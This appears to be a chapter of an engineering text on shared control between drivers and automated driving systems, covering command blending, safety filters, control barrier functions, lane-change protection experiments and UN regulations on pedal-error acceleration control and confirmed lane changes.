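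Taking the lower of the two acceleration requests makes the car slower even when neither the driver nor the machine makes a serious mistake. Suppose both requests have the same average, but each varies around it independently with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second squared. The lower request is then on average 0.17 metres per second squared below that shared average. After ten seconds the car is 1.7 metres per second, or 6 kilometres per hour, slower than it would otherwise be, and pressing the accelerator harder doesn't help while the machine's request is the lower one. The rule also passes false braking through at full strength, so the machine's braking request needs the very low error rate required of any brake that either the driver or the machine can apply alone.

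When two steering commands differ, the lower number is not a safe default, because neither direction is inherently safer and neither is a smaller angle. If the driver steers into a bend while the machine can no longer detect the lane markings and commands zero, choosing the smaller angle sends the car straight off the road.

### Two safe routes around one obstacle

Averaging the two commands also fails, and can do so even when both are right. Suppose a broken-down car blocks the middle of a wide, empty road. The driver turns the road wheels 3 degrees to the left, which would take the car past with its centre 2.5 metres to one side. The machine commands 3 degrees to the right, which would work equally well. The average is zero, so the car drives straight into the obstacle.

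Giving one party more weight helps only if the weight is extreme. If both cars are 1.8 metres wide, their centres must end up at least 1.8 metres apart sideways to avoid a collision. The sideways movement is roughly proportional to the steering angle, so if the machine's share is λ, the car's centre ends up 2.5 × (1 − 2λ) metres to the left. The car hits the obstacle for every λ between 0.14 and 0.86.

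A set is convex if every point on a straight line between two of its members also belongs to it. The safe steering angles in this example do not form a convex set, because some angles between them would cause a crash. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a study of robot arms, identifies this as a general weakness of blending in cluttered surroundings. It proposes blending first and then applying the safety check to the blended command. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) criticises blending for using only the machine's single best decision. In the example, the machine may well have determined that passing on the left was safe, but the command "3 degrees right" does not contain that information.

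A tolerance test avoids averaging the two commands, but it doesn't solve the problem. The commands differ by 6 degrees, which exceeds any sensible ε, so they fail the test. If the car holds its course while the two disagree, it hits the obstacle, even though the driver and the machine had each proposed a safe way around it.

### Agreeing with a set of safe commands

The machine can instead calculate all the commands that it considers safe and check whether the driver's is one of them. If it is, the car carries it out unchanged. If not, the car applies the safe command closest to the driver's. With S as the set of safe commands, the output is

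u* = the u in S that minimises ‖W(u − u_h)‖²

In this method, which engineers call a safety filter, u usually contains both a steering and an acceleration command. The weights in W put degrees and metres per second squared on a common scale, so they also determine whether the machine tends to correct a mistake by steering or braking.

In the obstacle example, the safe set S contains steering angles of at least 2.2 degrees to either side. The driver's 3 degrees to the left is in the set, so the car goes left, whatever the machine would have chosen. If the driver turns only 1 degree to the left, the car steers 2.2 degrees left. But if the driver holds the wheel nearly straight, a tremor from 0.1 degrees left to 0.1 degrees right would move the nearest safe angle from one side of the obstacle to the other, so the software needs a way to keep to a side once it has chosen one.

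The pedal rule, min(a_h, a_m), is a special case of choosing the safe command nearest to the driver's command a_h. The two rules give the same result when the machine classifies every acceleration up to a_m as safe.

If the machine approves any command within a set, the driver's command no longer has to match the one the machine would choose, which removes many pointless disagreements. But when the driver's command lies outside the set, the car does something the driver did not ask for. For example, if a driver rolls towards a stopped lorry with a foot on the accelerator, the filter replaces that command with braking. Because a safety filter lets the machine act alone whenever the driver's command is unsafe, it can prevent missed actions, which a strict AND cannot.

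### Planning nine seconds ahead

Naser and colleagues intended to replace the threshold in their Prius with an optimisation of this kind, which Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues set out in *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles*. A steering angle that is harmless for the next tenth of a second may still commit the car to a crash three seconds later, so the machine plans a whole trajectory, about nine seconds long. It does so in a loop:

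1. It measures the car's state and the driver's current steering angle δ_h and acceleration a_h.
2. It predicts where other road users will be and draws an ellipse around each of them, which grows with the uncertainty of the prediction.
3. It searches for the trajectory that stays closest to the driver's command while keeping the car on the road and outside every ellipse.
4. It carries out only the first command of that trajectory, then starts again, ten times a second.

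The difficulty is that nobody knows what the driver will do during those nine seconds. Vörös, Li and colleagues (2025) name this as a general problem in combining predictive control with a human driver. Schwarting and colleagues deal with it by assuming that the driver's current command stays constant and letting its importance fade. At each moment t of the plan, the cost is

β w(t) J_h + (1 − w(t)) J_t

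J_h is the weighted squared difference from the driver's command. J_t rewards progress along the road, smooth driving and staying near the middle of the lane. The weight w(t) starts at 1 and falls to 0.1 within half a second. Since β is 500, the driver's input largely determines the command the car is about to carry out, and the machine plans the rest.

As a result, the driver has something close to a second key for moving off. In a simulated left turn across traffic, the driver waited at the junction longer than safety required. The car did not set off on its own, because the driver's command outweighed the reward for progress in J_t.

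The evidence for the optimisation comes from simulations in which people used a real steering wheel and pedals. In the first study, the car never collided in 50 randomly generated traffic scenarios with deliberately unsafe inputs. In an extended version with 100 scenarios, Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues (2017), in *Safe nonlinear trajectory generation for parallel autonomy with a dynamic vehicle model*, again report no collisions. They also measured how far the machine departed from the driver's command, on a scale where 100% means the opposite extreme in both steering and acceleration. In one run with an aggressive driver, the intervention averaged 23% and peaked at 71%. With a calm driver in the same scenario, it averaged 3% and peaked at 16%.

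These results depend on the information available to the machine. In the simulations, it had an exact description of the road and a prediction for every other vehicle. In one comparison, it planned a merge in front of another car only when the ellipses did not grow with the uncertainty in those predictions. Designers of a real car would have to choose how fast the ellipses grow, which affects the balance between allowing dangerous commands and wrongly refusing safe ones.

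Schwarting and colleagues note that choosing between passing on the left and on the right makes the optimization problem non-convex, so the solver may settle on a trajectory that is safe but further from the driver's wishes than necessary. It may also find no trajectory, in which case the car needs a fallback.

### Control barrier functions

More recent filters avoid planning a long trajectory for every command. They use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the car is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter accepts a command only if

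rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Suppose h is the distance to the edge of the road in metres and α is 2 per second. At 1 metre from the edge the car may approach it at up to 2 metres per second, at 10 centimetres only at 0.2, and at the edge not at all. A driver in the middle of the road notices nothing, and the correction grows gradually as the car nears the edge.

Dallas, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety*, used such a function to keep a drifting car from spinning. They described the recoverable states by an ellipse in two quantities, the angle at which the car slides sideways and the speed at which it rotates. Steering affects the distance to the ellipse only through the car's rotation and slide, so their condition also includes the second derivative of h:

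h″ + p₁h′ + p₀h + s ≥ 0

Among the steering and torque changes that meet this condition, the filter picks those closest to the driver's. The slack term s ensures that a solution always exists. The optimisation penalises s heavily but doesn't forbid it, so the boundary is not absolute.

Dallas and colleagues tested the filter in a full-size research car that imitated a slippery surface while a driver drifted through figures of eight. The filter barely changed the driver's inputs far from the boundary, but near it added up to 5.5 radians of countersteer, almost a full turn of the steering wheel, and cut the torque by up to 407 newton metres. The car stayed under control. In a computer simulation using the driver's unfiltered commands from one stretch, the car spun out, although a driver who felt the car starting to spin might have reacted differently.

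The drift filter took less than 50 microseconds per command on average. The trajectory planner in the extended MIT study took up to 50 milliseconds in traffic, about a thousand times longer. But the planner handled junctions and other vehicles, while the filter enforced only one elliptical constraint.

*Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a version that keeps a car within a corridor. It uses a neural network trained to estimate V, the minimum distance from the corridor's edge that the best possible driving could guarantee over the next 12 seconds, even under worst-case disturbances. A state with a positive V is recoverable. The network also takes in the shape of the road ahead and the grip of the surface, so it works on tracks it wasn't trained on.

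At each step the filter tries out 129 candidate commands, including the driver's own. It predicts the state that each would lead to after a short time Δt and keeps those for which

V(next state) ≥ max{(1 − γΔt) V(current state), 0}

With γ = 3, the margin may shrink by at most 3% in a hundredth of a second. The filter applies the passing command closest to the driver's. If none passes, a recovery policy trained together with V takes control.

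In a test of the filter, a professional driver was told to try to leave the corridor in a full-size electric car, at up to 20.8 metres per second and close to the limit of its tyres. The car's centre of gravity stayed inside the corridor in every session, though the filter's definition of safety would allow a wheel to cross the line. The filter changed 84.1% of the driver's commands while the car was moving, but this figure is a poor guide to everyday use because the driver was trying to leave the corridor. The test also showed that the nearest safe command can be far from the original. Close to the edge, the applied steering pointed the same way as the driver's in only 12% to 37% of the corrected samples.

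The machine's safety calculation also depends on its estimate of the grip. In simulation, with a true friction coefficient of 0.92, the filter tolerated errors of about 0.10. The car left the corridor in 40% of trials when the estimate was 0.20 too low and in 43% when it was 0.20 too high. Underestimating grip caused failures because the filter's corrections didn't suit the car's actual behaviour. On a more slippery surface, with a true coefficient of 0.72, overestimating was much worse than underestimating. The car left the corridor in 73% of trials when the estimate was 0.20 too high and in 17% when it was 0.20 too low. In the real car, Sahin and colleagues confirmed containment only for smaller errors and on dry pavement.

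Two filters that use the same definition of safety can feel very different to the driver. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) compared a filter that applies the nearest safe command with a "last-resort" filter, which leaves the driver alone until the last possible moment and then overrides the controls completely. Both used the same neural network to judge safety. Each of 83 people drove in a racing simulator with one of the filters or with none. Those with the nearest-command filter reported more control, comfort and satisfaction than those with the last-resort filter, and they were at least as safe. Compared with no filter, the nearest-command filter improved safety and satisfaction without reducing the sense of control. The simulator didn't move, so the drivers judged smoothness without feeling any forces from the car.

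### Ignoring brief disagreements

Whichever test the designer chooses, its result can change briefly when a shadow misleads the camera for one frame or the driver's hand twitches. A car that responded to every such change would switch abruptly back and forth between two modes of control. The MIT Prius did something similar in its speed test, in which the machine took over repeatedly as the speed rose above the limit and fell back below it. Designers can reduce this switching with several kinds of filter, used alone or together.

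**Smoothing** replaces each difference with the average of recent differences. If a camera delivers 30 frames a second and the filter averages over one second, a single false reading of 10 degrees adds only a third of a degree. A sustained disagreement raises the average steadily, so larger disagreements pass the tolerance sooner. With a tolerance of 3 degrees, a disagreement of 10 degrees takes 0.3 seconds to pass it, and one of 4 degrees takes 0.75 seconds.

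**Persistence** requires the difference to exceed the tolerance in N samples in a row. Suppose the system takes 10 samples a second and each has a 5% chance of a random false reading. Without a filter, a false disagreement occurs every two seconds on average. With N = 3, it occurs about once in 14 minutes. The gain is smaller in practice because errors tend to last. For example, glare that corrupts one camera frame will probably corrupt the next. Persistence also ignores how far the difference exceeds the tolerance, so a violent wrong turn by the driver has to last as long as a slight one before the machine responds.

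Using separate thresholds for entering and leaving disagreement, called hysteresis, prevents rapid switching. The system might declare a disagreement when the two steering commands differ by more than 3 degrees and end it only when the difference falls below 1.5 degrees. A difference that hovers around 3 degrees then triggers one mode change instead of dozens. Naser and colleagues planned a hysteresis filter to reduce the number of takeovers in their Prius.

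**An allowance for reaction lag** deals with drivers who do the right thing slightly later than the machine. If the machine starts to turn the wheel into a bend at 20 degrees per second and the driver does exactly the same 0.3 seconds later, their commands differ by 6 degrees although both follow nearly the same line. To allow for this, the system can compare the driver's current command with the machine's commands over the last τ seconds and accept the closest match:

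the smallest |u_h(t) − u_m(t − s)| for s between 0 and τ must be at most ε

The allowance makes the test less strict just when the situation changes. If the machine detects an obstacle and begins to swerve, a driver who holds the wheel straight still matches the machine's command from 0.3 seconds earlier, so the system counts an inattentive driver as agreeing for that long.

Remote driving adds a delay on top of reaction time, because the driver's commands take time to reach the car. The system in *Shared Control of Teleoperated Vehicles with Delay Compensated Safety Filtering* (2025) uses a predictor to compensate for this delay and a control barrier function to make the command safe.

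### What waiting costs

At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), a filter that delays braking by 0.3 seconds adds 9 metres to the stopping distance. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and an obstacle stands just beyond the point where it would have stopped without the filter, it hits the obstacle at 12 metres per second (43 kilometres per hour).

The sensors and computer add delay before the filter, and the brakes add more after it. In the MIT Prius, the speed took about half a second to return to the limit after the machine first took over, even at little more than walking pace.

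The same 0.3 seconds matters much less when the car is standing still. If the machine waits for three clear samples in a row before letting the car move off, the driver probably won't notice the delay. A designer can therefore use different filters for different changes. For moving off, the machine can refuse immediately and agree only after a wait. For emergency braking, any wait makes the crash more severe, but without one, a single bad frame can brake the car on a clear motorway. Smoothing suits this case better than a fixed count of samples because strong evidence can trigger braking sooner.

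### A disagreement test on 420 hours of driving

In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) tested a tolerance combined with a smoothing filter on a large amount of real driving. Their system compares two machines rather than a driver and a machine, and it calls in the human when the machines disagree. Like two-key control, it has to decide when two steering commands are too far apart.

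One machine was the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot. The other was a neural network that calculated a steering angle from a video of the road. The test for disagreement has three steps:

1. Limit both steering angles to the range from −10 to +10 degrees and divide them by 10, so that each lies between −1 and +1.
2. Take the difference between them in each video frame and add up the differences over 30 frames, or one second.
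3. Report a disagreement if the sum exceeds a threshold. The best threshold was 10.

A sum of 10 over 30 frames corresponds to an average difference of 3.3 degrees. A steady difference of 3 degrees never triggers the test, while a difference of 5 degrees triggers it after about 0.7 seconds and one of 20 degrees, the largest possible, after less than 0.2 seconds. The limit on the angles keeps one extreme value from dominating the sum, but it also hides disagreements in sharp bends. If one machine commands 12 degrees and the other 40, both count as 10 and the difference is zero.

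The data came from 16 Teslas that had driven 420 hours on Autopilot. The driver took over or Autopilot handed back control 6,500 times. Fridman and colleagues treated each of these disengagements as a sign of a situation that a human could handle better. They defined a disengagement period as the five seconds before the event and the one second after it. The sum distinguished these periods from ordinary driving with 90.4% accuracy.

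That figure applies to a balanced test, in which half the one-second samples came from disengagement periods. On the road, such periods make up only 2.6% of driving time (6,500 events of six seconds each, or 39,000 of 1,512,000 seconds). An average hour contains about 93 seconds of disengagement periods and 3,507 seconds of ordinary driving. If the test is wrong 9.6% of the time in both, it correctly flags 84 of the 93 seconds but also wrongly flags 337 of the 3,507. Only 84 of the 421 flagged seconds, or one in five, would then come from disengagement periods.

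The true share could be higher or lower. Some of the flags counted as false may mark difficult moments when the driver chose not to intervene. A driver may also switch Autopilot off for an ordinary reason, such as leaving the motorway, which the study still counts as a difficult situation. The 9.6% is the average of the two error rates, which may differ.

The researchers used the test to show messages on a screen in a Tesla Model S, and one correct flag in five may be acceptable for that purpose. Their computer took less than 200 milliseconds from camera image to display, and in a demonstration during the evening rush hour it warned the driver of several difficult situations in advance. If the test were used as a second key, it would block the steering command for seven minutes of every hour, wrongly for more than five and a half of them.

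For half the flags to be right, the test would have to falsely flag only 2.4% of ordinary driving, a quarter of the present rate, while still catching nine in ten disengagement periods. Raising the threshold reduces false flags but misses more disengagement periods. Some of the false flags probably come from stretches where either steering angle would have kept the car in its lane, and a test that only compares two commands cannot distinguish these from real danger.

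## When the driver acts and the machine may refuse

To check a lane change, a machine has to detect that the driver is moving over and whether another vehicle is in the way. It does not need its own steering angle to compare with the driver's. Researchers at the University of Tsukuba in Japan have tested several versions of this check in a driving simulator, and their results show what drivers do when a car resists or refuses their steering.

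### From the first turn of the wheel to a refusal

Muslim and Itoh (2021), in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, describe a system that works in four steps:

1. It detects that the driver has turned the steering wheel more than 0.088 radians (5 degrees) towards the next lane.
2. It checks the stretch of that lane from beside the front of the car to 49 metres behind it.
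3. If another vehicle is there, it sounds an alarm and either stiffens the steering wheel or takes over the steering, depending on where that vehicle is.
4. After a takeover, it waits until the danger has passed, sounds another tone and returns the steering to the driver about three seconds later.

Waiting for the wheel to turn is simpler than inferring a plan from the driver's glances at the mirror, but it leaves the machine less time to respond. Drivers in the simulator turned the wheel about 11 to 17 degrees on average when overtaking was safe, so they had made between a quarter and a half of the turn before they reached the 5-degree threshold and the machine reacted. In a car with a 15:1 steering ratio and 2.7 metres between its axles, holding the wheel at that threshold for one second at 80 kilometres per hour moves the car about half a metre sideways. With a lower threshold, the machine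 would catch the lane change earlier but would also react to ordinary corrections within the lane.

Soft protection needs only a motor that resists the driver's steering. In the Tsukuba simulator, the resistance rises from 1.5 newton metres to as much as 9.6. At that maximum, the driver of a car with a wheel 38 centimetres across has to pull at the rim with about 50 newtons, the weight of 5 kilograms, instead of 8 newtons.

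Hard protection has to disconnect the steering wheel from the road wheels, which the simulated car does with steer-by-wire. Reconnecting them is delicate, because the car will swerve right if the driver is still holding the steering wheel well to the right. The system therefore nudges the steering wheel towards the angle of the road wheels before restoring the link.

The driver keeps control of the pedals throughout. This matters because people usually change lanes to pass a slower vehicle, so a driver whose lane change has just failed is closing in on that vehicle and needs to brake.

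### Soft and hard protection compared

An earlier Tsukuba experiment compared an audible warning, a stiffer wheel (soft protection) and cancelled steering (hard protection) for drivers who began to change lanes with another car in their blind spot. Hard protection prevented more collisions than the other two. Soft protection did about as well as the warning. Both leave the decision to a driver who cannot see the other car, and in the formulas for case β both depend on the chance that this driver abandons the lane change.

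Muslim and Itoh's *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems* reports a later comparison covering more hazards. Forty drivers, in four groups of ten, each made four lane changes with another vehicle in a dangerous position: partly visible ahead to the side, partly visible in the mirror, hidden in the blind spot, or approaching fast from behind. One group drove without support, one with soft protection and one with hard protection. The fourth had an adaptive system, which cancelled the driver's steering only when the other vehicle was in the blind spot and stiffened the wheel in the other three situations.

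The unsupported group had 27 collisions in 40 lane changes, the soft group 10, the adaptive group 5 and the hard group none. The difference between no support and hard protection is far too large to be chance, but the difference between the soft and adaptive groups could be. A simple comparison of those two gives a p-value of about 0.15, and even that treats four lane changes by one driver as if four different people had made them.

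Hard protection also returned the car to its original lane faster. In *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions*, a thesis by the same researcher under his full name, Alzamili (2020) measured an average return time of 3.15 seconds without support, 2.55 with the stiffer wheel, 2.07 with the adaptive system and 1.16 when the machine steered alone. Drivers under hard protection turned the steering wheel further than any other group. They evidently did not understand what the car was doing, but their steering did not affect its path because the wheel was disconnected.

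### Hazards outside the machine's limits

The machine could detect the danger in all of those lane changes, but Alzamili's first experiment also included dangers that it could not detect. Forty-eight drivers took part, half with soft protection and half with hard. The machine intervened when the driver turned the wheel more than 0.033 radians (2 degrees) towards a vehicle that was within 5 metres or 2 seconds of contact.

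Each driver met four hazards. Two were cars in the blind spot, which the machine was designed to detect. In the third, a car came up from behind at 100 kilometres per hour. It was a little under three seconds away, which put it outside the machine's limits, but the driver could see it in the mirror. The fourth began with a motorcycle in the blind spot. After the driver or the machine broke off the lane change, the vehicle ahead stopped suddenly, and the machine could not detect that it had stopped. Braking alone would almost never prevent the crash, so the driver had to steer.

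| Crashes in 48 events per cell | Soft protection | Hard protection |
|---|---|---|
| Within the machine's limits: side | 6 | 0 |
| Within the machine's limits: rear-end | 1 | 3 |
| Outside the machine's limits: side | 23 | 20 |
| Outside the machine's limits: rear-end | 9 | 20 |
| All crashes | 39 | 43 |

Hard protection prevented every side crash it was designed to prevent, but lost its entire advantage in the last hazard. Drivers with a stiff wheel could force their way round the stopped vehicle, while those with a disconnected wheel could not, much as in Inagaki's example of the tanker. The difference in rear-end crashes was statistically significant only for hazards outside the machine's limits.

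The totals were nearly equal because the study was designed so that half the events were ones the machine could not handle. Hard protection had 4 fewer crashes than soft protection per 48 events within the machine's limits, and 8 more per 48 events outside them. At these rates, hard protection would have fewer crashes overall if hazards the machine can handle were more than twice as common as those it cannot. The numbers are small and the ratio is rough, but widening what the machine can detect may improve hard protection more than making it more forceful would.

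The 43 side crashes outside the limits may point to a different weakness: drivers may take a freely turning wheel as permission, when it means only that the machine has detected nothing. Muslim and Itoh report that drivers assumed the systems were completely reliable. It is uncertain how much this contributed to the crashes, because no group in this experiment drove without a system, and people misjudge the speed of cars in their mirrors anyway.

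### A month with the adaptive system

Muslim and Itoh (2021) tested whether drivers do better once they know the system, following 42 people through four weekly sessions. In the first session, participants drove without support. In the second, they read two pages about the adaptive system and then used it. The third added half an hour of training with an illustrated manual, and the fourth added half an hour of practice while an experimenter explained how the steering wheel behaves. Every driver met all four hazards in every session, so each session had 42 events per hazard and 168 in total.

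| Position of the other vehicle | What the machine does | Crashes, week 1 (no system) | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly visible ahead to the side | Stiffens wheel to 5 N·m | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly visible in the mirror | Stiffens wheel to 7 N·m | 13 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Approaching fast from behind | Stiffens wheel to 9.6 N·m and slows car | 21 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Blind spot | Cancels the driver's steering | 35 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
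| All | | 77 | 26 | 8 | 0 |

Most of the initial improvement came in the blind-spot situation, where the machine could overrule the driver. When the danger was a fast car, even the stiffest steering setting barely helped at first, because drivers could see the car, thought they had room and steered through the resistance. The system also slowed their own car to 70 kilometres per hour. This helps a driver who stays behind the slow vehicle, but it may have put those who changed lanes at greater risk, because they entered the faster car's path at a lower speed.

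Muslim and Itoh counted a crash whenever the time to collision fell below one second. Nine blind-spot "crashes" could therefore occur under hard protection, because drivers still controlled their speed and could get that close to a collision without touching anything. The final count of zero uses the same definition. In the fourth week, 21 of the 168 events still came within two seconds of a collision, 18 of them in the blind spot.

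Drivers' own steering also changed. Their largest wheel angle during a hazardous lane change averaged about 6 degrees without support. It rose to 10 in the first week with the system, when many steered against it or overcorrected. After training, the average fell to 3 degrees and then to 2.

Drivers' understanding of the system rose from week to week, but their trust rose and fell. They had expected a good deal of the system, and their trust dropped once they had used it. Both their trust and their willingness to use such a system in a real car rose after the first training session and dipped slightly after the second. Muslim and Itoh take the dip, together with a narrower spread of answers, as a sign that drivers had learned what the system could and could not do. That is plausible, but the dip may be due to chance, since its p-value of 0.0501 narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance.

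The study also cannot separate the effects of training from those of practice, as Muslim and Itoh acknowledge. Everyone went through the sessions in the same order and met the same four hazards each week, and there was no untrained group for comparison. By the fourth week, an attentive driver would have expected a car in the next lane. Most car buyers will also never get an hour of individual instruction, so the 26 crashes in the second week are probably a better guide to a new owner's experience than the absence of crashes in the fourth.

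### Being helped and being forbidden

The simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan cite suggest that drivers accept help more readily than prohibition. Automatic braking does something the driver failed to do, whereas a car that blocks a lane change contradicts a decision the driver has just made, often for a reason the driver cannot see.

The evidence that drivers find soft protection more acceptable than hard protection is weak. In the blind-spot experiment with three kinds of support, drivers accepted cancelled steering as readily as a stiffer wheel. Alzamili found that drivers were more willing to use hard protection when the hazard lay within the machine's limits, and soft protection when it did not. People seem to mind a refusal less when it turns out to be right, and to want a way to override it when it may be wrong.

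The blind spot is a good case for an exception to the principle that the driver is in charge. A driver who cannot see the other car lacks the information to use that authority well, and the collision counts favour the machine. The suddenly stopping vehicle is a good case for the principle, because the driver had the necessary information while the machine controlled the steering.

Regulators have been wary of letting cars override drivers. In 2022, a UN working party discussed a new system that would limit a driver's acceleration. The expert from OICA, the international association of carmakers, noted that regulators had so far not accepted "overriding the driver" in simpler systems such as automatic emergency braking. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to start discussions on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (ACPE)* (2022), which reproduces the minutes, also records that the German expert thought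 such systems needed regulation for this reason. The resulting regulation was in force three years later.

### Pressing the wrong pedal

The system deals with a driver who means to brake but hits the accelerator. The driver presses hard, thinking it is the brake, and naturally reacts by pressing harder when the car lurches forward.

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2025), a specification for what it calls "acceleration control for pedal error", accepts that current technology cannot determine the driver's true intention. It relies instead on two signs that must occur together: an obstacle immediately in the car's path and a press on the accelerator that is faster and deeper than usual.

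Requiring both a reported obstacle and an abrupt press of the pedal keeps wrong refusals rare. Suppose the sensors falsely report an obstacle at one start in 100 and the driver presses abruptly at one start in 100. If the two are unrelated, the machine wrongly refuses one start in 10,000, which few drivers would ever notice. However, a driver who presses the wrong pedal gently gets no help.

At the 2022 meeting, the Swedish expert asked whether emergency braking could do the same job. ISO gives two reasons why it usually can't. Emergency braking gives priority to the driver's input, so it doesn't suppress acceleration while the driver is pressing the accelerator, even by mistake. Its sensors are also meant to detect objects further away and have difficulty with a wall or shop window just in front of the bumper.

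Under soft protection, a driver can override the machine's steering by pulling harder on the wheel. Pressing harder on the accelerator would not work as an override, because drivers also do this when they mistake it for the brake. Existing systems therefore use other signs of intent. SoraNews24's *All cars in Japan to have systems preventing accidents* (2025) reports that the car accelerates normally if the driver has recently pressed the brake, is going uphill or has used a turn signal, and that Toyota already sells such a feature. The uphill exception is needed, for example, when a driver is climbing a steep ramp towards a garage wall.

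### The test in UN Regulation No. 175

UN Regulation No. 175, which covers cars that need no clutch pedal, came into force on 23 June 2025, according to the UN treaty record. A stricter version, the 01 series of amendments, followed on 11 January 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要* (2026), a summary from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), describes the main test. The car faces a vehicle, wall or pedestrian target at 1.0 and 1.5 metres, and the tester presses the accelerator all the way down.

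In a test from a standstill, the car must either avoid the obstacle or hit it at no more than 8 kilometres per hour and at least 30% slower than it would be travelling if the obstacle weren't there. A second test starts with the car creeping, as an automatic does when the driver releases the brake. In this test, the car must either avoid the obstacle or begin to limit its acceleration no later than the moment of impact, and there is no cap on impact speed.

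The standstill test limits impact speed and leaves the acceleration to the manufacturer, but the speed limit implies a limit on acceleration. A car that accelerates steadily and reaches 8 kilometres per hour after 1.5 metres is accelerating at 1.6 metres per second squared, or at 2.5 if it reaches that speed after 1.0 metre. With the pedal down, a car capable of 4 metres per second squared would hit a wall 1.5 metres away at 12.5 kilometres per hour after 0.87 seconds. If it only just passes the test, it hits the wall at 8 kilometres per hour after 1.35 seconds, with about 60% less energy. From 1.0 metre, the 30% condition is stricter than the 8 kilometres per hour limit for this car and holds it to about 7.

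An extra half second is little time for a driver who still believes their foot is on the brake. A car that barely meets the regulation therefore helps mainly by reducing the force of the impact, while a car that stops short of the obstacle far exceeds what the regulation requires.

In steering terms, this is hard protection because the driver cannot override it by force, but the refusal need only be partial. The system applies the two-key rule for moving off in one narrow situation. The machine agrees by default and refuses only when both signs are present. The driver can also switch the system off beforehand. MLIT lists a mandatory visual warning when the system acts, a display showing the driver when it is off, and conditions for it to come back on.

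The original version tested only starts from a standstill towards vehicles and walls. The stricter rule added pedestrians, creeping cars and light goods vehicles in 2026, according to MLIT's announcement. Neither test covers faster driving. According to a planning paper for Japan's car assessment programme, pedal errors in moving cars happen at all speeds from low to high and appear to cause large losses to society. The programme has rated pedal-error systems since 2018 and plans to add a test for moving cars in the 2027 fiscal year at the earliest.

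### How strong the case is, and who requires the system

The argument for the rule starts from how often drivers press the wrong pedal. UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’* reports that older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely than others to do so. In British crash data, seven out of eight cases involved automatics, though this figure would be more informative with the share of cars on the road that are automatic.

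Neither number measures how many crashes the system prevents. The PARTS comparison does provide such evidence for emergency braking. For this system, the American expert asked in 2022 for data on costs and benefits, and the French expert asked about false positives. Comparing insurance claims or police reports for otherwise similar cars would answer the American expert's question. False positives are harder to measure, because a car that hesitates for a moment in a car park leaves no police record.

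Governments are moving to require the system without such a comparison. Japan's original rule makes it compulsory for new models of automatic passenger car from September 2028, and for imported ones a year later, according to MLIT's summary. The stricter version applies to new models from September 2030 and to models already in production from September 2032. In October 2025, South Korea's transport ministry proposed requiring the system in passenger cars from January 2029 and in vans and trucks of up to 3.5 tonnes from January 2030, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Pedal Misoperation Prevention Devices for New Cars Starting in 2029*.

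The United Nations record lists 59 parties to Regulation No. 175. The regulation belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals but decide for themselves whether to make a system compulsory. The United States is not a party to the agreement, and its expert asked at the start why Japan wanted to use that agreement.

A global version would come under a separate 1998 agreement, which the United States has joined. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum had the proposal to develop one on its agenda in March 2025 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a draft UN GTR on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error*, 2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 175* lists the working group's papers from early 2026, which include tests by Transport Canada, a Korean analysis of pedal-error cases and a plan by carmakers and suppliers for a driving-simulator experiment. One paper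 already adapts the wording of Regulation No. 175 for a global rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error* lists a paper for the group's third meeting, on 8 May 2026, about coordinating the remaining research.

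## When the machine proposes and the driver must confirm

In the Tsukuba simulator, drivers started each lane change and the machine could oppose it. In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, such as overtaking a slow lorry on a motorway, the machine proposes the manoeuvre and the driver decides whether it goes ahead.

### From proposal to lane change

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets out this exchange in detail. UNECE is the UN Economic Commission for Europe, and countries outside Europe also apply its vehicle regulations. This one covers supervised automation (Level 2). A confirmed lane change goes through five steps:

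1. The machine finds a reason for the manoeuvre, such as the slow lorry, and proposes it with a visual signal. It must not propose crossing a line that cars may not cross, or a move that it knows would force other road users to brake or swerve unreasonably.
2. The driver checks the mirrors and the road. The machine has to leave enough time for this.
3. The driver confirms. Without a confirmation, the machine must not start the manoeuvre.
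4. The machine checks again. Even with the driver's approval, it may go ahead only if the next lane is clear, the reason for the manoeuvre still exists and the car will be able to settle into stable driving afterwards.
5. The car signals, normally for at least three seconds before its first wheel crosses the line, and then moves over in one continuous movement. The driver can still override it by steering. This must take no more than 50 newtons of force, about what the stiffest setting in the Tsukuba simulator required at the rim.

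The machine has to check again because the driver's approval can go out of date while the car is signalling. In three seconds, an approaching car travelling 30 kilometres per hour faster gets 25 metres closer. A gap that was large enough when the driver looked may be too small when the car reaches the line.

The regulation also limits how small the gap behind may be. A vehicle approaching in the next lane must be able to stay at least one second's travel behind the car that pulls out, without braking harder than 3 metres per second squared. Suppose the car pulling out travels at v metres per second and the approaching vehicle is Δv faster and starts to brake after 0.4 seconds. The gap in metres then has to be at least

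0.4Δv + Δv²/6 + v

For a car at 80 kilometres per hour and another approaching at 130, this gap is 60 metres. If the approaching vehicle has not been fully visible to the sensors for a second beforehand, the 0.4 seconds becomes 1.4 and the gap grows to 74 metres.

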